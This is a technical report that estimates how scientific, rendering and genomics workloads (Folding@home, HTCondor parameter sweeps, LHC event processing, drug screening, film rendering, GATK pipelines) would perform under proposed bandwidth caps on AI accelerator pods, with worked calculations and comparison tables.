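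The weak point in Folding@home's network was its central servers. The National Science Foundation's *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19* recounts that Gregory Bowman, who leads the project, noticed an unusual strain on the servers and at first suspected a bug. The cause was traffic from all the new volunteers. Each home connection carried little of it, but they all led to the same few servers.

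### How much data a GPU would move

The atom counts that Zimmerman and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of Folding@home's traffic. Their model of the virus's main protease, an enzyme it needs to reproduce, has 64,791 atoms, most of them in the surrounding water. Each atom's position and velocity take six numbers to record, so at four bytes per number the whole model takes about 1.6 MB. A machine also needs a description of the forces, which brings the initial download to a few megabytes.

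The output is larger because researchers want a series of snapshots. One snapshot of the positions takes about 0.8 MB, or about 55 KB without the water. The table compares the output with the daily allowances worked out earlier for each cap, assuming no compression and the same 500 nanoseconds of simulation per GPU per day as before.

| Atoms saved | Time between snapshots | Output per accelerator-day | Compared with Scher and Thiergart's 84 MB | Compared with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 43 GB | Compared with Lucid Computing's 150 GB |
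|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 ns | 3.9 GB | 46 times | 9% | 2.6% |
| All | 1 ns | 390 MB | 4.6 times | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Protein only | 0.1 ns | 280 MB | 3.3 times | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Protein only | 1 ns | 28 MB | 33% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Every row fits easily within the two looser caps, setting aside Lucid's rule that pods may only answer model requests. Under the tightest cap, only the version that sends the least data runs at full speed, though that might be good enough for many purposes. The study of the Alzheimer's protein used a lag time of 10 nanoseconds, so one snapshot per nanosecond would have been enough for its model, and the team put fresh water around its starting shapes anyway. Someone studying quick movements, or the water itself, would have to do more of the analysis inside the pod and send out only the conclusions.

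A typical home connection is faster than these caps allow, so running over one doesn't show that a workload would tolerate the caps. An upload speed of 20 megabits per second is 2.5 MB/s, more than a GPU's share under any of the three. Each GPU's share under Scher and Thiergart's cap is 977 bytes per second, about a seventh of the speed of a dial-up modem. Folding@home started in the days of dial-up, but its processors were also far slower. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) gives a simulation speed of about 1 nanosecond per processor-day. At that speed, with one snapshot saved per nanosecond, even the full protease model would have produced less than 1 MB of snapshots a day.

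### A small and selected sample

Folding@home has shrunk since 2020. At the end of October 2025 it ran at 12.9 petaFLOPS (thousandths of an exaFLOPS), or 24.8 by the more generous count, about a fortieth of the peak. Rosetta@home, a BOINC project that predicts and designs protein structures, ran at about 0.49 petaFLOPS in September 2020. In a later count, it ran at about 0.07 petaFLOPS on about 23,000 active machines.

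Data centres are far larger. An NVIDIA H100 has a theoretical peak of about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 190 of them would match Folding@home's 12.9 petaFLOPS. That number is too low because the project makes low assumptions about its volunteers' hardware, but even 1,900 H100s would be a tiny part of a large AI data centre, which can have more than 100,000 accelerators.

Volunteer projects are also a selected group, because scientists brought problems that fit or reshaped them until they did. Problems that wouldn't fit are missing from the record. Anderson advises against volunteer computing for work that needs extreme amounts of memory or storage, or that has very large files relative to the computing it needs. A cap would also hurt this last kind of work the most.

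The amount of computing that volunteers donate is also a poor guide to demand for data-centre chips. Anderson estimated that a project the size of Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars and gravitational waves, gets about 1 petaFLOPS for roughly $100,000 a year. Renting that much from Amazon would have cost $42 million. Some of this research would go ahead at commercial prices, but much of it probably exists only because the computing is free.

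## Parameter sweeps, random sampling and drug screening on batch systems

Universities, laboratories and companies also run independent tasks on machines they pay for, so this work is better evidence of demand than donated computing. They usually use a batch system, a program that queues jobs from many users and starts each one when a suitable machine is free.

Much of this work is called high-throughput computing. *High-Throughput Computing (HTC) and its Requirements*, part of the manual for the widely used batch system HTCondor, contrasts it with high-performance computing. Supercomputer users measure operations per second because they want one large job to finish soon, while high-throughput users care about operations per month or year because they want to complete as many jobs as possible. *High Throughput Computing* (2023), a course from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, lists two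 common forms. A parameter sweep repeats one calculation with different input values, and a pipeline applies the same operations to many files.

A cap that delays every job by an hour matters little to these users, as long as the machines have other jobs to run in the meantime.

### A sweep of 10,000 settings

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to simulate an outbreak for every combination of 100 infection rates and 100 recovery times, which requires 10,000 simulations. Each simulation takes one GPU an hour. The sweep would take 14 months on a single GPU, or ten hours on a thousand GPUs if a batch system such as HTCondor kept them all supplied with work.

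The epidemiologist starts by writing a short text file that names the program, gives the memory and disk space each run needs, and ends with an instruction to queue 10,000 copies. HTCondor's *Submitting a Job* explains that one such file can describe any number of runs. HTCondor numbers the copies from 0 to 9,999, and each copy uses its number to look up its pair of settings and label its results.

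Every machine in the pool also has a description, which lists its hardware and its owner's rules about which jobs can run on it. A component called the negotiator matches jobs to machines by comparing their descriptions, according to HTCondor's *Policy Configuration for Execute Hosts and for Submit Hosts*. If 1,000 GPUs are free, 1,000 runs start and the rest wait.

HTCondor copies the program and its input files into a temporary folder on the chosen machine, then copies any new files back when the run ends. According to HTCondor's *Submitting Jobs Without a Shared File System*, the software postpones some transfers when starting them all at once would overload the sending machine. A capped pod would need a similar queue, because a thousand simultaneous downloads are the kind of burst that sets off an alarm.

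Some runs will fail, normally with an error code, and HTCondor can then restart them from scratch, up to a limit the user sets (five in the example in HTCondor's *Automatically managing a job*). A retry on a faulty machine may fail again, so CERN's *Retry jobs in case of failure* recommends allowing up to three retries and avoiding the machine that just failed. If a run ran out of memory because it needed more than the epidemiologist expected, HTCondor can repeat it with a larger request. OSG, which runs a shared pool for American researchers, advises this only when fewer than about a fifth of the jobs need the extra memory.

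When the sweep ends, 10,000 result files are on the machine the epidemiologist submitted it from, and a short script combines them. If 40 are missing, the epidemiologist can resubmit the whole sweep and have HTCondor skip every run whose results already exist and are newer than its inputs.

The runs never communicate with each other, but they can still use a lot of bandwidth. Suppose the program and its fixed data take up 10 MB and each result takes up 1 MB. A GPU that completes 24 runs a day receives 240 MB and sends 24 MB. Scher and Thiergart's cap allows it 84 MB each way, so the sweep would take nearly three times as long as it would without the cap. Almost all of the incoming data is the same 10 MB, sent repeatedly. The HTCondor manual warns that resending identical files wastes network capacity, and describes how administrators can serve them from a cache. With a cache inside the pod,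 incoming traffic falls to almost nothing and the sweep runs at full speed under all three caps.

### The size of the pools

OSG operates the Open Science Pool, which gives researchers at American academic institutions access to capacity contributed by more than a hundred institutions. *OSPool Boasts 48% Growth in Users* (Dorros, 2026) reports that 730 people used the pool to run 421 million jobs in the twelve months to spring 2026. They ran more than half a million jobs each on average, and the total was over twice the 185 million of 2024. The data network that supplies the pool transferred 462 million files, or roughly one per job, but without file sizes that figure doesn't show how the jobs would perform under a cap.

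EGI (2026), a federation of hundreds of data centres, also reports computing time. Its 1.24 million processor cores did 8 billion core-hours of high-throughput work in 2025, equivalent to about three quarters of them running all year. The work was divided into 351 million jobs, averaging about 23 core-hours each. The number of jobs fell by 12 percent during the year while core-hours rose by 8 percent, so the average job grew by almost a quarter, which would make the work better suited to capped pods. But job sizes can vary widely around the average, and only job-by-job records can show how much. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) provides such records for a French centre.

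The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. CERN, which runs the collider, says the grid has about 1.4 million cores and 1.5 exabytes (1.5 million terabytes) of storage across more than 170 sites. The grid runs over 2 million tasks a day, which averages about 17 core-hours per task if all the cores are busy. It partners with EGI and the Open Science Grid, so adding its totals to theirs would count some machines twice.

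Nearly all of these figures describe ordinary processors, so they don't show whether the work would fit on capped GPUs, which depends on the kind of task.

### Random sampling

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by averaging many random trials. An engineer who wants to know how much radiation gets through a concrete wall can simulate particles one at a time, choosing at random how far each travels before it hits an atom and which way it bounces, and count those that come out on the other side. With N independent trials whose outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of the average is

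error = σ/√N

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many trials. If one particle in 10,000 gets through, the engineer needs about 100 million particles to estimate that fraction to within one percent, and 10 billion for a tenth of a percent.

The trials don't depend on each other, so 10,000 machines can each simulate 10,000 particles. Each machine only has to return its number of trials n, the sum S of their outcomes, and the sum Q of the squared outcomes. Adding these up over all the machines gives the overall average and its spread:

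average = ΣS/Σn

σ² ≈ ΣQ/Σn − average²

Each machine returns three eight-byte numbers, or 24 bytes, so 10,000 machines return 240 KB in total. That is about 0.3 percent of what a single GPU could send in a day under the tightest cap. Simulating a hundred times as many particles makes the result more precise, but each machine still returns only three numbers.

The machines need different random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting value called a seed, and two machines with the same seed simulate the same particles. If all 10,000 machines used the same seed, the engineer would have 10,000 distinct particles instead of 100 million, and the formula would understate the error by a factor of 100. The usual remedy is a generator with many separate streams. Each run can use its HTCondor number to pick a stream, so the machines still don't need to communicate.

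### Particle collisions

In collider physics, an event is the record of one crossing of the beams. Software uses the detector's signals to identify the particles produced, and it can process each event independently, so a task is a file of events. Physicists also simulate events by the Monte Carlo method to compare with the real ones. Those tasks take a few settings and a random seed as input, but their output can be large.

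For real events, the grid expects to store and analyse about 200 petabytes of data in each year of the collider's operation, according to WLCG's *Welcome to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid*. If the cores read all of it once, that would be about 390 MB per core-day. Actual traffic is much heavier, because sites exchange copies and physicists read the same data many times. CERN reports that worldwide transfers exceeded 260 GB/s in 2022, at the end of the collider's second long shutdown. A day at that rate would be 16 GB per core, about forty times the first estimate.

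The higher figure is probably a peak, and it includes copies that no task reads immediately. But it excludes traffic within each site, which a cap around each pod would also restrict. CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre in the grid, lists long-distance links of 100 Gb/s and roughly ten times that bandwidth between storage and computing machines inside a site.

A GPU does the work of several cores, so it needs several cores' worth of data. A GPU that replaced ten cores would need 3.9 GB a day on the lower estimate and 160 GB on the higher one. The lower figure is well within the two looser caps, which allow each GPU 43 GB and 150 GB a day. The higher figure slightly exceeds even the looser of these, Lucid Computing's. Both figures far exceed Scher and Thiergart's cap. Event processing could therefore exceed every cap proposed so far, even though it is embarrassingly parallel.

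This will matter more if the physicists move to GPUs. Litmaath (2026), in *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC*, expects GPUs to do a growing share of event reconstruction, and an upgrade will increase data volumes from 2030. Litmaath also warns that input data must not become the bottleneck too quickly at the new facilities where physicists will analyse results, and calls for fast local storage and networks there. The experiments already have some experience with restricted links because they borrow time on supercomputers, where limited network access is one of the remaining obstacles.

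### Drug screening

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and blocking it. Docking software estimates how well a molecule would fit, which lets chemists search libraries of billions of molecules for a few to test in the laboratory. The software scores each molecule independently of the others.

*EXSCALATE* (Gadioli, Vitali and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the largest screens, which scored more than 70 billion molecules against 15 pockets on coronavirus proteins, over a trillion evaluations. For each molecule, the program tried 256 starting positions in the pocket and adjusted each one to improve a rough geometric score. It then grouped similar results, rescored the 30 most promising with a more detailed chemical scoring formula, and kept the best score. It treated the pocket as rigid, which saves a lot of computing but is less realistic.

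The screen took 60 hours on two supercomputers, Marconi100 and HPC5. The published speeds imply about 2,300 nodes in total, each with four NVIDIA V100 GPUs. That is about 9,200 GPUs, or 23,000 GPU-days over the 60 hours.

The library took up 3.3 TB in its most compact form, with one line of text per molecule, and 59 TB with the position of every atom, which the docking program needed. The program worked through the library one pocket at a time, so it had to read the larger files 15 times, or 885 TB in total. Over 23,000 GPU-days, that is about 38 GB per GPU-day. Much of this data transfer was avoidable, because all 15 pockets took up just 29 MB and each GPU could have held them all and read each molecule once. Each GPU could also have received the compact text and worked out the atoms' positions itself, with some extra computing.

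| How molecules reach the GPU | Input per accelerator-day | Compared with Scher and Thiergart's 84 MB | Compared with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 43 GB | Compared with Lucid Computing's 150 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom positions, read again for each pocket (as run) | 38 GB | 460 times | 89% | 26% |
| Atom positions, read once for all pockets | 2.6 GB | 30 times | 6% | 1.7% |
| Compact text, read once | 140 MB | 1.7 times | 0.3% | 0.1% |

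The second comparison favors the screen as run, because the 43 GB allowance assumes two GPUs per node. If four GPUs shared the same 1 MB/s link, each would get 22 GB a day, and the screen would take about 1.8 times as long. Lucid's cap leaves more headroom, but a GPU four times as fast as a V100 would use all of it.

Gadioli and colleagues kept their output small by saving only a description of each molecule and its best score. Saving the 30 rescored positions for every molecule and pocket would have taken 26 PB, or more than a terabyte per accelerator-day, several times what even Lucid would allow. Their program gives the same answer every time, so they can recompute the position of any molecule that looks interesting. They give the size of the final output as 7.3 TB in one place and 64 TB in another. The larger figure would make sense if each pocket's results repeated the 3.3 TB of descriptions.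 Even 64 TB is under 3 GB per accelerator-day, and sending out only the top-scoring thousandth would reduce that to about 3 MB.

Traffic also depends on how thoroughly the software examines each molecule. *A Review on Parallel Virtual Screening Softwares for High Performance Computers* (2021) describes how Jens Glaser and colleagues screened a billion compounds in 21 hours on the Summit supercomputer, which had about 27,600 V100 GPUs. If the screen kept all of them busy, each scored one molecule every two seconds, while Gadioli and colleagues' GPUs, the same model, scored about 500 a second. With molecule files of the same size, the slower method would need about 35 MB of input per accelerator-day, a thousandth of what the faster one needs, and would fit within the tightest cap.

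The faster screen could get around the tightest cap in two ways. First, a pod could generate its share of the library from a list of ingredients and reactions instead of receiving the molecules, since chemists build much of these libraries by simulating known reactions on a computer. Second, a pod could load the molecules while Scher and Thiergart's fast connection is open. A pod of 128 V100s that scored all the pockets together would get through about 660 GB of molecules in the 48 hours before the connection opened again, and copying that much data takes 13 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

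### Sweeps of large simulations

In some sweeps, each run is too big for one machine. A weather service, for example, may run the same forecast 50 times from slightly different starting conditions to find out how certain the forecast is. The runs are independent of each other, but each one is tightly coupled internally, so the size of the pod matters more than the cap on its outside link.

If each forecast needs 64 GPUs, two fit exactly into one of Scher and Thiergart's 128-GPU pods and run at full speed, even though their cap is the tightest. A 72-GPU rack has room for one forecast, with eight GPUs left over for smaller jobs. On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-GPU nodes, a forecast would have to spread over 32 nodes, with capped links between them. If the weather service refined its model until each forecast needed 100 GPUs, only the 128-GPU pod could hold one, leaving 28 GPUs for other work.

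A forecast slightly too large for one pod can sometimes still be practical when split between two. Suppose the boundary between the halves is 1,000 cells long and 100 cells high. With ten four-byte values per cell, each half sends 4 MB to the other at every step. If a step takes a tenth of a second to compute, the earlier formula gives a slowdown of 1.3 at Lucid's 125 MB/s and about 320 at Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s. The actual slowdown would probably be higher, because real models often exchange several layers of cells, more than once per step, and some also need totals for the whole globe.

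Software can link tasks that are otherwise independent. Gadioli and colleagues ran their drug screen in jobs of 32 nodes. No molecule's score depended on another's, but the nodes had to coordinate whenever they read or wrote files, because the storage system works best with a few large, orderly requests. On capped pods, someone would have to change how the program handles files or keep each job inside one pod.

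### Tasks that have to wait for earlier results

Not all random sampling splits up as easily as the radiation example. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method common in statistics and physics, each sample is a small random change to the one before, so the samples form a chain that has to run in order. Neighbouring samples resemble each other, which makes each one less informative. If the chain takes about τ steps to forget where it was, the error is roughly

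error = σ√(τ/N)

Researchers can run many chains side by side, but every chain has to get away from its arbitrary starting point before its samples are of any use. If that takes b steps, dividing N useful samples among M chains gives

speedup = (b + N)/(b + N/M)

If each Markov chain discards b = 10,000 burn-in steps and the chains collect N = 1,000,000 samples in total, a hundred chains running in parallel finish about 50 times as fast as one. Adding more chains can't raise the speedup above 101 times. A faster network wouldn't raise that limit, because the chains don't exchange data.

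In one variant, replica exchange, the chains do communicate. Each simulates the same molecule at a different temperature, and occasionally two of them swap temperatures so that a chain stuck in one shape can heat up and escape. To decide on a swap, the program needs only each chain's energy, a single eight-byte number. A GPU that sent one every second would use less than one percent of its share under Scher and Thiergart's cap. If the program were carelessly written to swap the molecules' atoms instead of their temperatures, each swap would take a GPU 27 minutes at that share for the 1.6 MB coronavirus protease model that Folding@home used.

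Other searches use earlier results to choose each trial. An engineer shaping a turbine blade might test 50 designs at a time, use the scores to pick the next 50, and stop after 20 rounds. If each trial takes an hour, the search takes at least 20 hours, and extra GPUs help only if the engineer makes the rounds bigger. The search program sends out a few numbers describing each design and gets back a score, so an interconnect cap hardly affects the search. A slow trial matters more because it can hold up the whole round. Many search programs avoid this by starting a new trial whenever one finishes.

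AI developers search for good training settings in the same way, with small models that each fit inside a pod. Scher and Thiergart expect well-chosen limits to have little effect on these smaller training runs.

Drug screens can also run in rounds. The same review of screening software describes a search through 1.4 billion compounds that used several docking programs in sequence. When a quick program runs first and a more thorough one rechecks its best results, the second has to wait for the first but needs only a list of promising molecules from it.

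A cap causes delays when a later task needs the full output of an earlier one. If a simulation continues from a saved state of 100 GB, fetching that state would take 13 minutes at Lucid's limit, 28 hours at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, and more than nine days at Scher and Thiergart's. The batch system can avoid the transfer by starting the next task in the pod that already holds the file.

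## Rendering film frames and animation

Rendering turns a description of a three-dimensional scene into a picture. Film studios do it on render farms, which are large pools of computers that work through a queue of jobs, as scientific batch systems do. The jobs rarely exchange data, but each one needs a very large scene as input. Rendering is therefore a good test of how well independent jobs run under an interconnect cap when their inputs are large.

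### Why the work splits

A film is divided into sequences, sequences into shots (one camera set-up each), and shots into frames, usually 24 for every second. Disney Animation's *Filmmaking Process* lists 41 sequences and 144,355 frames for *Zootopia 2*, or 288,710 images for the 3D version, which needs one for each eye. Animators settle where everything is in every frame before a shot reaches the render farm. No frame needs the finished image of another, so the farm can render them in any order.

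A single frame can also be split among machines. In path tracing, the method behind most modern film images, the renderer sends rays from the camera through each pixel, follows them as they bounce off surfaces at random, and adds up the light each path carries to the camera. The pixel's colour is the average over many paths. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, like the count of particles that get through a concrete wall, and its random error shows up as grain. A farm can give each machine one tile of the picture, or it can give every machine the whole picture and a share of the paths, then combine their averages.

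Splitting a frame across machines uses more bandwidth, though. A ray can bounce almost anywhere, so a machine that renders only one corner of the picture may still need the whole scene. Ten machines sharing a frame would then load the scene ten times for the same amount of computing, so the traffic per accelerator-day would be ten times higher. This makes a run of whole frames a much better task for a capped pod than a tile of a single frame.

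### One frame on the farm

When an artist submits a shot, the farm's software queues its frames and assigns each to a free machine. Computer Graphics World reported that for *Big Hero 6* (2014), Disney had 55,000 processor cores at four sites in Los Angeles and San Francisco and ran 400,000 jobs a night. Over a 12-hour night, that averages less than two core-hours per job, so many were probably quick tests.

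The machine first reads the scene description, which lists the objects, their positions and materials, the lights and the camera. It then reads the geometry and textures that the description refers to. Studios rarely publish these files, but Disney Animation has released a version of the island from its 2016 film as the *Moana Island Scene*. The data for one frame is 93 GB, and the animation for the rest of the shot adds 131 GB. In *Digesting the Elephant*, Wald, Cherniak and colleagues (2020) count 261 million distinct four-sided patches in the scene, or 82.4 billion when every copy of the repeated plants and pebbles is included. The files are much smaller than the second count would suggest because they store each repeated object once, with a list of places to put it.

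Most farms keep a cache between the machines and the main storage. The first request for a file pulls it across the network, and later requests get the local copy. Google Cloud's *Picture this* describes this arrangement for studios that rent machines far from their own storage, with up to 9 TB on a single cache server. Studio Daily reported in 2017 that Sony's artists in Vancouver similarly worked from local copies of data also held in the Los Angeles area.

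After loading the scene, the renderer sorts the geometry into nested boxes so that it can find what a ray hits without testing every surface. It then traces the paths and writes out the image. A high-definition frame with 8 bits per colour takes about 8 MB, according to StorageReview. A 4K frame with four 16-bit values per pixel takes about 71 MB before compression, and studios often save extra layers so that they can adjust parts of the picture later. Other software combines the layers and puts the frames in order.

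The tracing takes most of the time, and the amount varies by film. Data Center Dynamics reported 8,000 thread-hours per frame for *Avatar: The Way of Water* (a thread is one stream of instructions, and a core usually runs two). The same report equates this with 3,000 cloud processors running for an hour, which is less than half as much. For the sequel, *Avatar: Fire and Ash*, befores & afters' *Powering a VFX Oscar winner* (2026), an article sponsored by the chipmaker AMD, gives a total of 1.25 billion hours for the final shots. The film runs about three and a quarter hours, and according to fxguide's *From capture to compute*, the studio Wētā FX delivered roughly 40 percent of it at 48 frames per second, in stereo. That makes about 800,000 images, at some 1,600 processor-hours each.

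### The same shot with and without a cache

Suppose a studio renders a five-second shot of the Moana island, 120 frames long, and one GPU takes an hour per frame, so the shot needs five GPU-days. Without a cache, the pod loads the island's 93 GB again for every frame, plus about 1 GB of animation. With a cache, it loads the island and all the animation once, 224 GB in total. Disney also offers the same files compressed, at 45 GB for the island and 24 GB for the animation, and a pod could receive these and unpack them itself.

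| How the scene reaches the GPU | Input per accelerator-day | Compared with Scher and Thiergart's 84 MB | Compared with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 43 GB | Compared with Lucid Computing's 150 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched for every frame | 2.3 TB | 27,000 times | 52 times | 15 times |
| Fetched for every frame, compressed | 1.1 TB | 13,000 times | 25 times | 7 times |
| Cached for the whole shot | 45 GB | 530 times | 104% | 30% |
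| Cached for the whole shot, compressed | 14 GB | 160 times | 32% | 9% |

The cache cuts traffic by a factor of 50 to 80 and needs only a few hundred gigabytes of local disk. With it, GPUs under Lucid's cap would never wait for data, whereas without it they would sit idle more than 85 percent of the time. This comparison leaves aside that Lucid's pods may only answer model requests. Keeping the island in place for a whole sequence would reduce traffic further. Most of the remaining traffic would be animation, about 5 GB per accelerator-day when compressed.

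A cache also helps because studios render the same shot many times. Data Center Dynamics reports an average of around 500 iterations per shot for *The Way of Water*. If only the lighting has changed since the last version, the pod needs a new lighting file and can reuse the rest.

Some of this no longer holds with small pods. On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-GPU nodes, every node that works on the shot has to load its own copy of the island. The compressed and cached version still runs at full speed if the studio splits the shot among no more than four nodes and each loads its files during an earlier job. Four nodes take 15 hours to render the shot, whereas a studio in a hurry would normally spread the frames over 60 nodes and finish in an hour. With the cap, each of those 60 nodes would first spend more than 12 hours loading the island. The farm could still render as many frames in a month,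 but a director who asked for the shot on Monday evening would see it on Tuesday morning instead of the same night.

Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, even the best row in the table is unworkable over the slow connection. The finished frames are also too large for it, since 24 frames of 71 MB come to 1.7 GB a day. The fast connection they would open every 48 hours solves both problems. A pod of 128 GPUs would render about 51 of these shots between openings. The files for those shots come to 11.5 TB uncompressed, which would take less than four minutes to load at 400 Gb/s, and sending out the finished frames would take about ten seconds. The pod would need enough disk space for both the files and the frames.

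The result depends heavily on the assumed hour per frame. Preview renders may take a minute, in which case even the traffic for a cached scene may exceed the caps unless the pod reuses the scene for many previews. Final frames can take far longer. If one GPU did the work of 64 ordinary processors, it would need about 25 hours to render an image from *Fire and Ash*, and the traffic in every row would fall by a factor of 25, provided the scene was no bigger than Disney's island scene. It probably was bigger, since Disney's scene is a decade old and the company says it lacks motion blur and large numbers of lights, both common in production.

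Wētā's totals for *Fire and Ash* allow a rough check that doesn't rely on the island. The film took up 140 PB of disk space, or 2.7 GB for each processor-day of final rendering. With 64 processors to a GPU, that would be 172 GB per accelerator-day, slightly more than Lucid would allow. This overestimates what rendering writes, because simulations and discarded versions produced much of the data, while the processor-days cover only the final shots. But it leaves out everything the machines read.

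However, data per hour of computing rose more than sevenfold between *The Way of Water* and *Fire and Ash*, unless Wētā FX changed how it counts. The studio gives 18.5 PB as the total for *The Way of Water*, and its visual effects supervisor, Eric Saindon, told The Art of VFX that *Fire and Ash* needed fewer computing hours. A fixed cap would have become much tighter over those three years, even without faster chips.

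### Simulations, oversized scenes and artists at work

Water, smoke and fire come from simulations that run before rendering and are tightly coupled, like weather forecasts. Wētā's artists ran quick versions of their fires in a couple of hours and detailed ones overnight, mostly on a single machine with a lot of memory, according to befores & afters. They spread a simulation over several machines mainly for the largest events, such as an exploding ship and a fire tornado 300 metres high. Most of this work would fit inside a pod of 72 or 128 GPUs, so it could still use the pod's fast links.

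A simulation's results cause more trouble than the simulation itself. A cloud of smoke on a grid of a billion cells, with a density and a temperature stored in two bytes each, takes 4 GB per frame. It changes in every frame, so caching doesn't help. A GPU rendering 24 frames a day would need 96 GB a day, about two thirds of its allowance under Lucid's cap and more than twice its allowance under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's. Leaving out the empty cells can shrink the files a great deal. Another option is to simulate and render the smoke in the same pod, so that the data never crosses the link.

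Some scenes are too big for one GPU's memory. Wald and Parker (2022), in *Data Parallel Path Tracing in Object Space*, list the usual solutions: load parts of the scene as needed, send parts between machines, or leave the parts in place and send the rays. They built a renderer that sends the rays, and divided the Moana island scene among eight GPUs in four machines joined by 10 Gb/s Ethernet. When a ray left the part of the scene on one GPU, the program forwarded it to another as a 36-byte record. One view needed 1.3 million such transfers per frame at one path per pixel, and rendered at 7.9 frames per second.

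That is about 370 MB/s across the eight GPUs, or 4 TB per accelerator-day. All eight would fit inside one large pod, where none of this traffic counts toward the cap. Across capped two-GPU nodes, the same job would run roughly 90 times slower. Few studios would notice, because this way of rendering film-style images is virtually non-existent in practice, according to Wald and Parker. GPU memory has also grown, and Pixar's Dylan Sisson says in VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026) that NVIDIA's newest cards can hold 99 percent of the studio's shots.

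Interactive work, in which an artist moves a lamp and watches the picture change, belongs on uncapped machines. Larger memory has made GPUs more useful for this work, and Pixar's staff told VFX Voice that they see full frames almost in real time once a shot is in memory. Under a cap, loading the shot is slow. The compressed Moana shot would take nine minutes to load at Lucid's limit if nobody else in the rack was using the link, and 19 hours at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's. The picture then has to reach the artist's screen. A good compressed video stream needs 2.5 MB/s, so Lucid's cap would serve 50 artists from a rack of 72 GPUs, and a 1 MB/s cap wouldn't serve one.

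### Which chips studios use

Most film rendering still runs on ordinary processors, which a cap on AI chips wouldn't affect. Pixar's farm consists of AMD server processors, according to AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026), and they also made up much of the hardware behind *Fire and Ash*. An AMD executive said at a conference panel reported by CRN that Pixar's *Elemental* took 153,000 cores. For *The Way of Water*, Wētā outgrew its own data centre and ran 3.3 billion thread-hours on Amazon's cloud in eight months, according to AWS's *Avatar*, an average of about 565,000 threads at a time.

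Studios are doing more of their rendering on GPUs. *Toy Story 5* (2026) was the first Pixar feature to render final frames with XPU, which runs on CPUs and GPUs together. On one sequence from the film, Pixar measured XPU as up to twice as fast as its old renderer on CPUs alone and up to four times as fast with a GPU added, so the GPU contributed about as much as the server CPU, which has dozens of cores. NVIDIA's *Visual Effects Multiplier* reports that Wylie Co., an effects studio that worked on *Dune*, is moving nearly everything to GPUs.

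But these are mostly not the GPUs that AI companies buy. Pixar's published tests used the RTX A6000, a workstation card, and Pixar names NVIDIA's RTX PRO line in its announcement of the new renderer. It isn't obvious how a rule would classify such cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, covers AI accelerators but not consumer GPUs or ordinary processors. A workstation card has something in common with both AI accelerators and consumer GPUs.

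Even if all rendering moved to capped chips, it wouldn't fill many of them. NVIDIA's article cites an estimate of nearly 10 billion core-hours a year for photoreal effects and stylised animation, which would keep about 1.1 million cores busy. If one GPU replaces 64 cores, that work would need about 18,000 GPUs, less than a fifth of the number in one large AI data centre. The estimate may be low, since *The Way of Water* alone would account for about a sixth of it, assuming two threads per core. Studios with a choice would also usually buy NVIDIA's graphics cards instead, because its A100 and H100 data-centre chips lack the cards' ray-tracing circuits and have to trace rays in software.

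## Genomics pipelines: independent samples with large files

Laboratories can analyze each genome independently, but every genome arrives as a large new file that they usually process once. Caching therefore helps much less than it does in film rendering, where a studio renders the same scene many times and a local copy removes most of the traffic. GPUs now process a genome in minutes or hours instead of most of a day, so they need new files at a high rate.

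### From raw reads to a list of variants

The most common kind of sequencing machine reads short fragments of DNA, typically 150 letters from each end, and software works out where each of these "reads" belongs in the genome. Single reads contain errors, so laboratories often aim for 30-fold coverage, an average of 30 reads at each position. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so this comes to 93 billion letters in about 620 million reads. The raw file also stores a quality score for every letter, an estimate of how likely that letter is to be wrong.

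The standard free software is the Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK). A typical GATK pipeline, like the baseline in *Benchmarking accelerated next-generation sequencing analysis pipelines* (Samarakoon, Fournous and colleagues, 2025), starts with alignment. A program finds where each read best matches a reference genome, which is a standard human sequence. It can align each pair of reads independently, so any number of machines can each process part of the file. Each machine needs a copy of the reference, which is a few gigabytes and can be kept for the next genome.

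A program then sorts the reads by position. A read can match anywhere in the genome, so reads from one stretch of a chromosome are scattered through the file, and the program has to bring all the sample's reads together. It also marks duplicates, because the laboratory often copies the DNA before sequencing it, and two copies of one fragment would otherwise count as independent evidence. Duplicates start and end at the same positions, so they are easy to find once the reads are sorted.

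GATK next corrects quality scores that are too high or too low. To find them, it counts how often letters with a given score disagree with the reference, skipping positions where people are known to differ. Several machines can share the counting and add up their totals, but the correction rewrites the entire file.

The last step for a single genome is variant calling, which lists the places where the person's DNA differs from the reference. GATK's HaplotypeCaller reconstructs the likely sequences wherever the reads disagree with the reference, while Google's DeepVariant uses a neural network. Both need only the reads that cover the region being processed, so the work can be divided by position in the genome. When Samarakoon and colleagues ran several chromosomes at once on the same GPUs, GPU utilization rose from about 8–15 percent to 18–42 percent.

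Sorting one genome's reads would be slow if they were spread over several capped pods, but there is little reason to spread them. *GeNePi* (Marangoni, Furia et al., 2026) describes a GPU pipeline that speeds up well with up to four GPUs, after which adding more isn't worth the cost. Processing a genome therefore fits easily within one server, and only the raw file and the results have to cross the link.

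### File sizes and run times

The raw reads take up 186 GB at one byte per letter and one per quality score, but they compress well. A letter has only four possible values, so it fits in two bits, and many recent sequencers round their scores to four levels, which take at most two more. That reduces the reads to 47 GB, plus a little for their names. A reasonable estimate is therefore 50 GB for the raw file and about the same for the aligned one, although older sequencers with finer scores produce larger files. The results are far smaller, since a genome's variants, around 5 million of them, should compress to a few hundred megabytes. If a doctor wants only the variants likely to matter for cancer, Marangoni and colleagues can filter the list down to 132.

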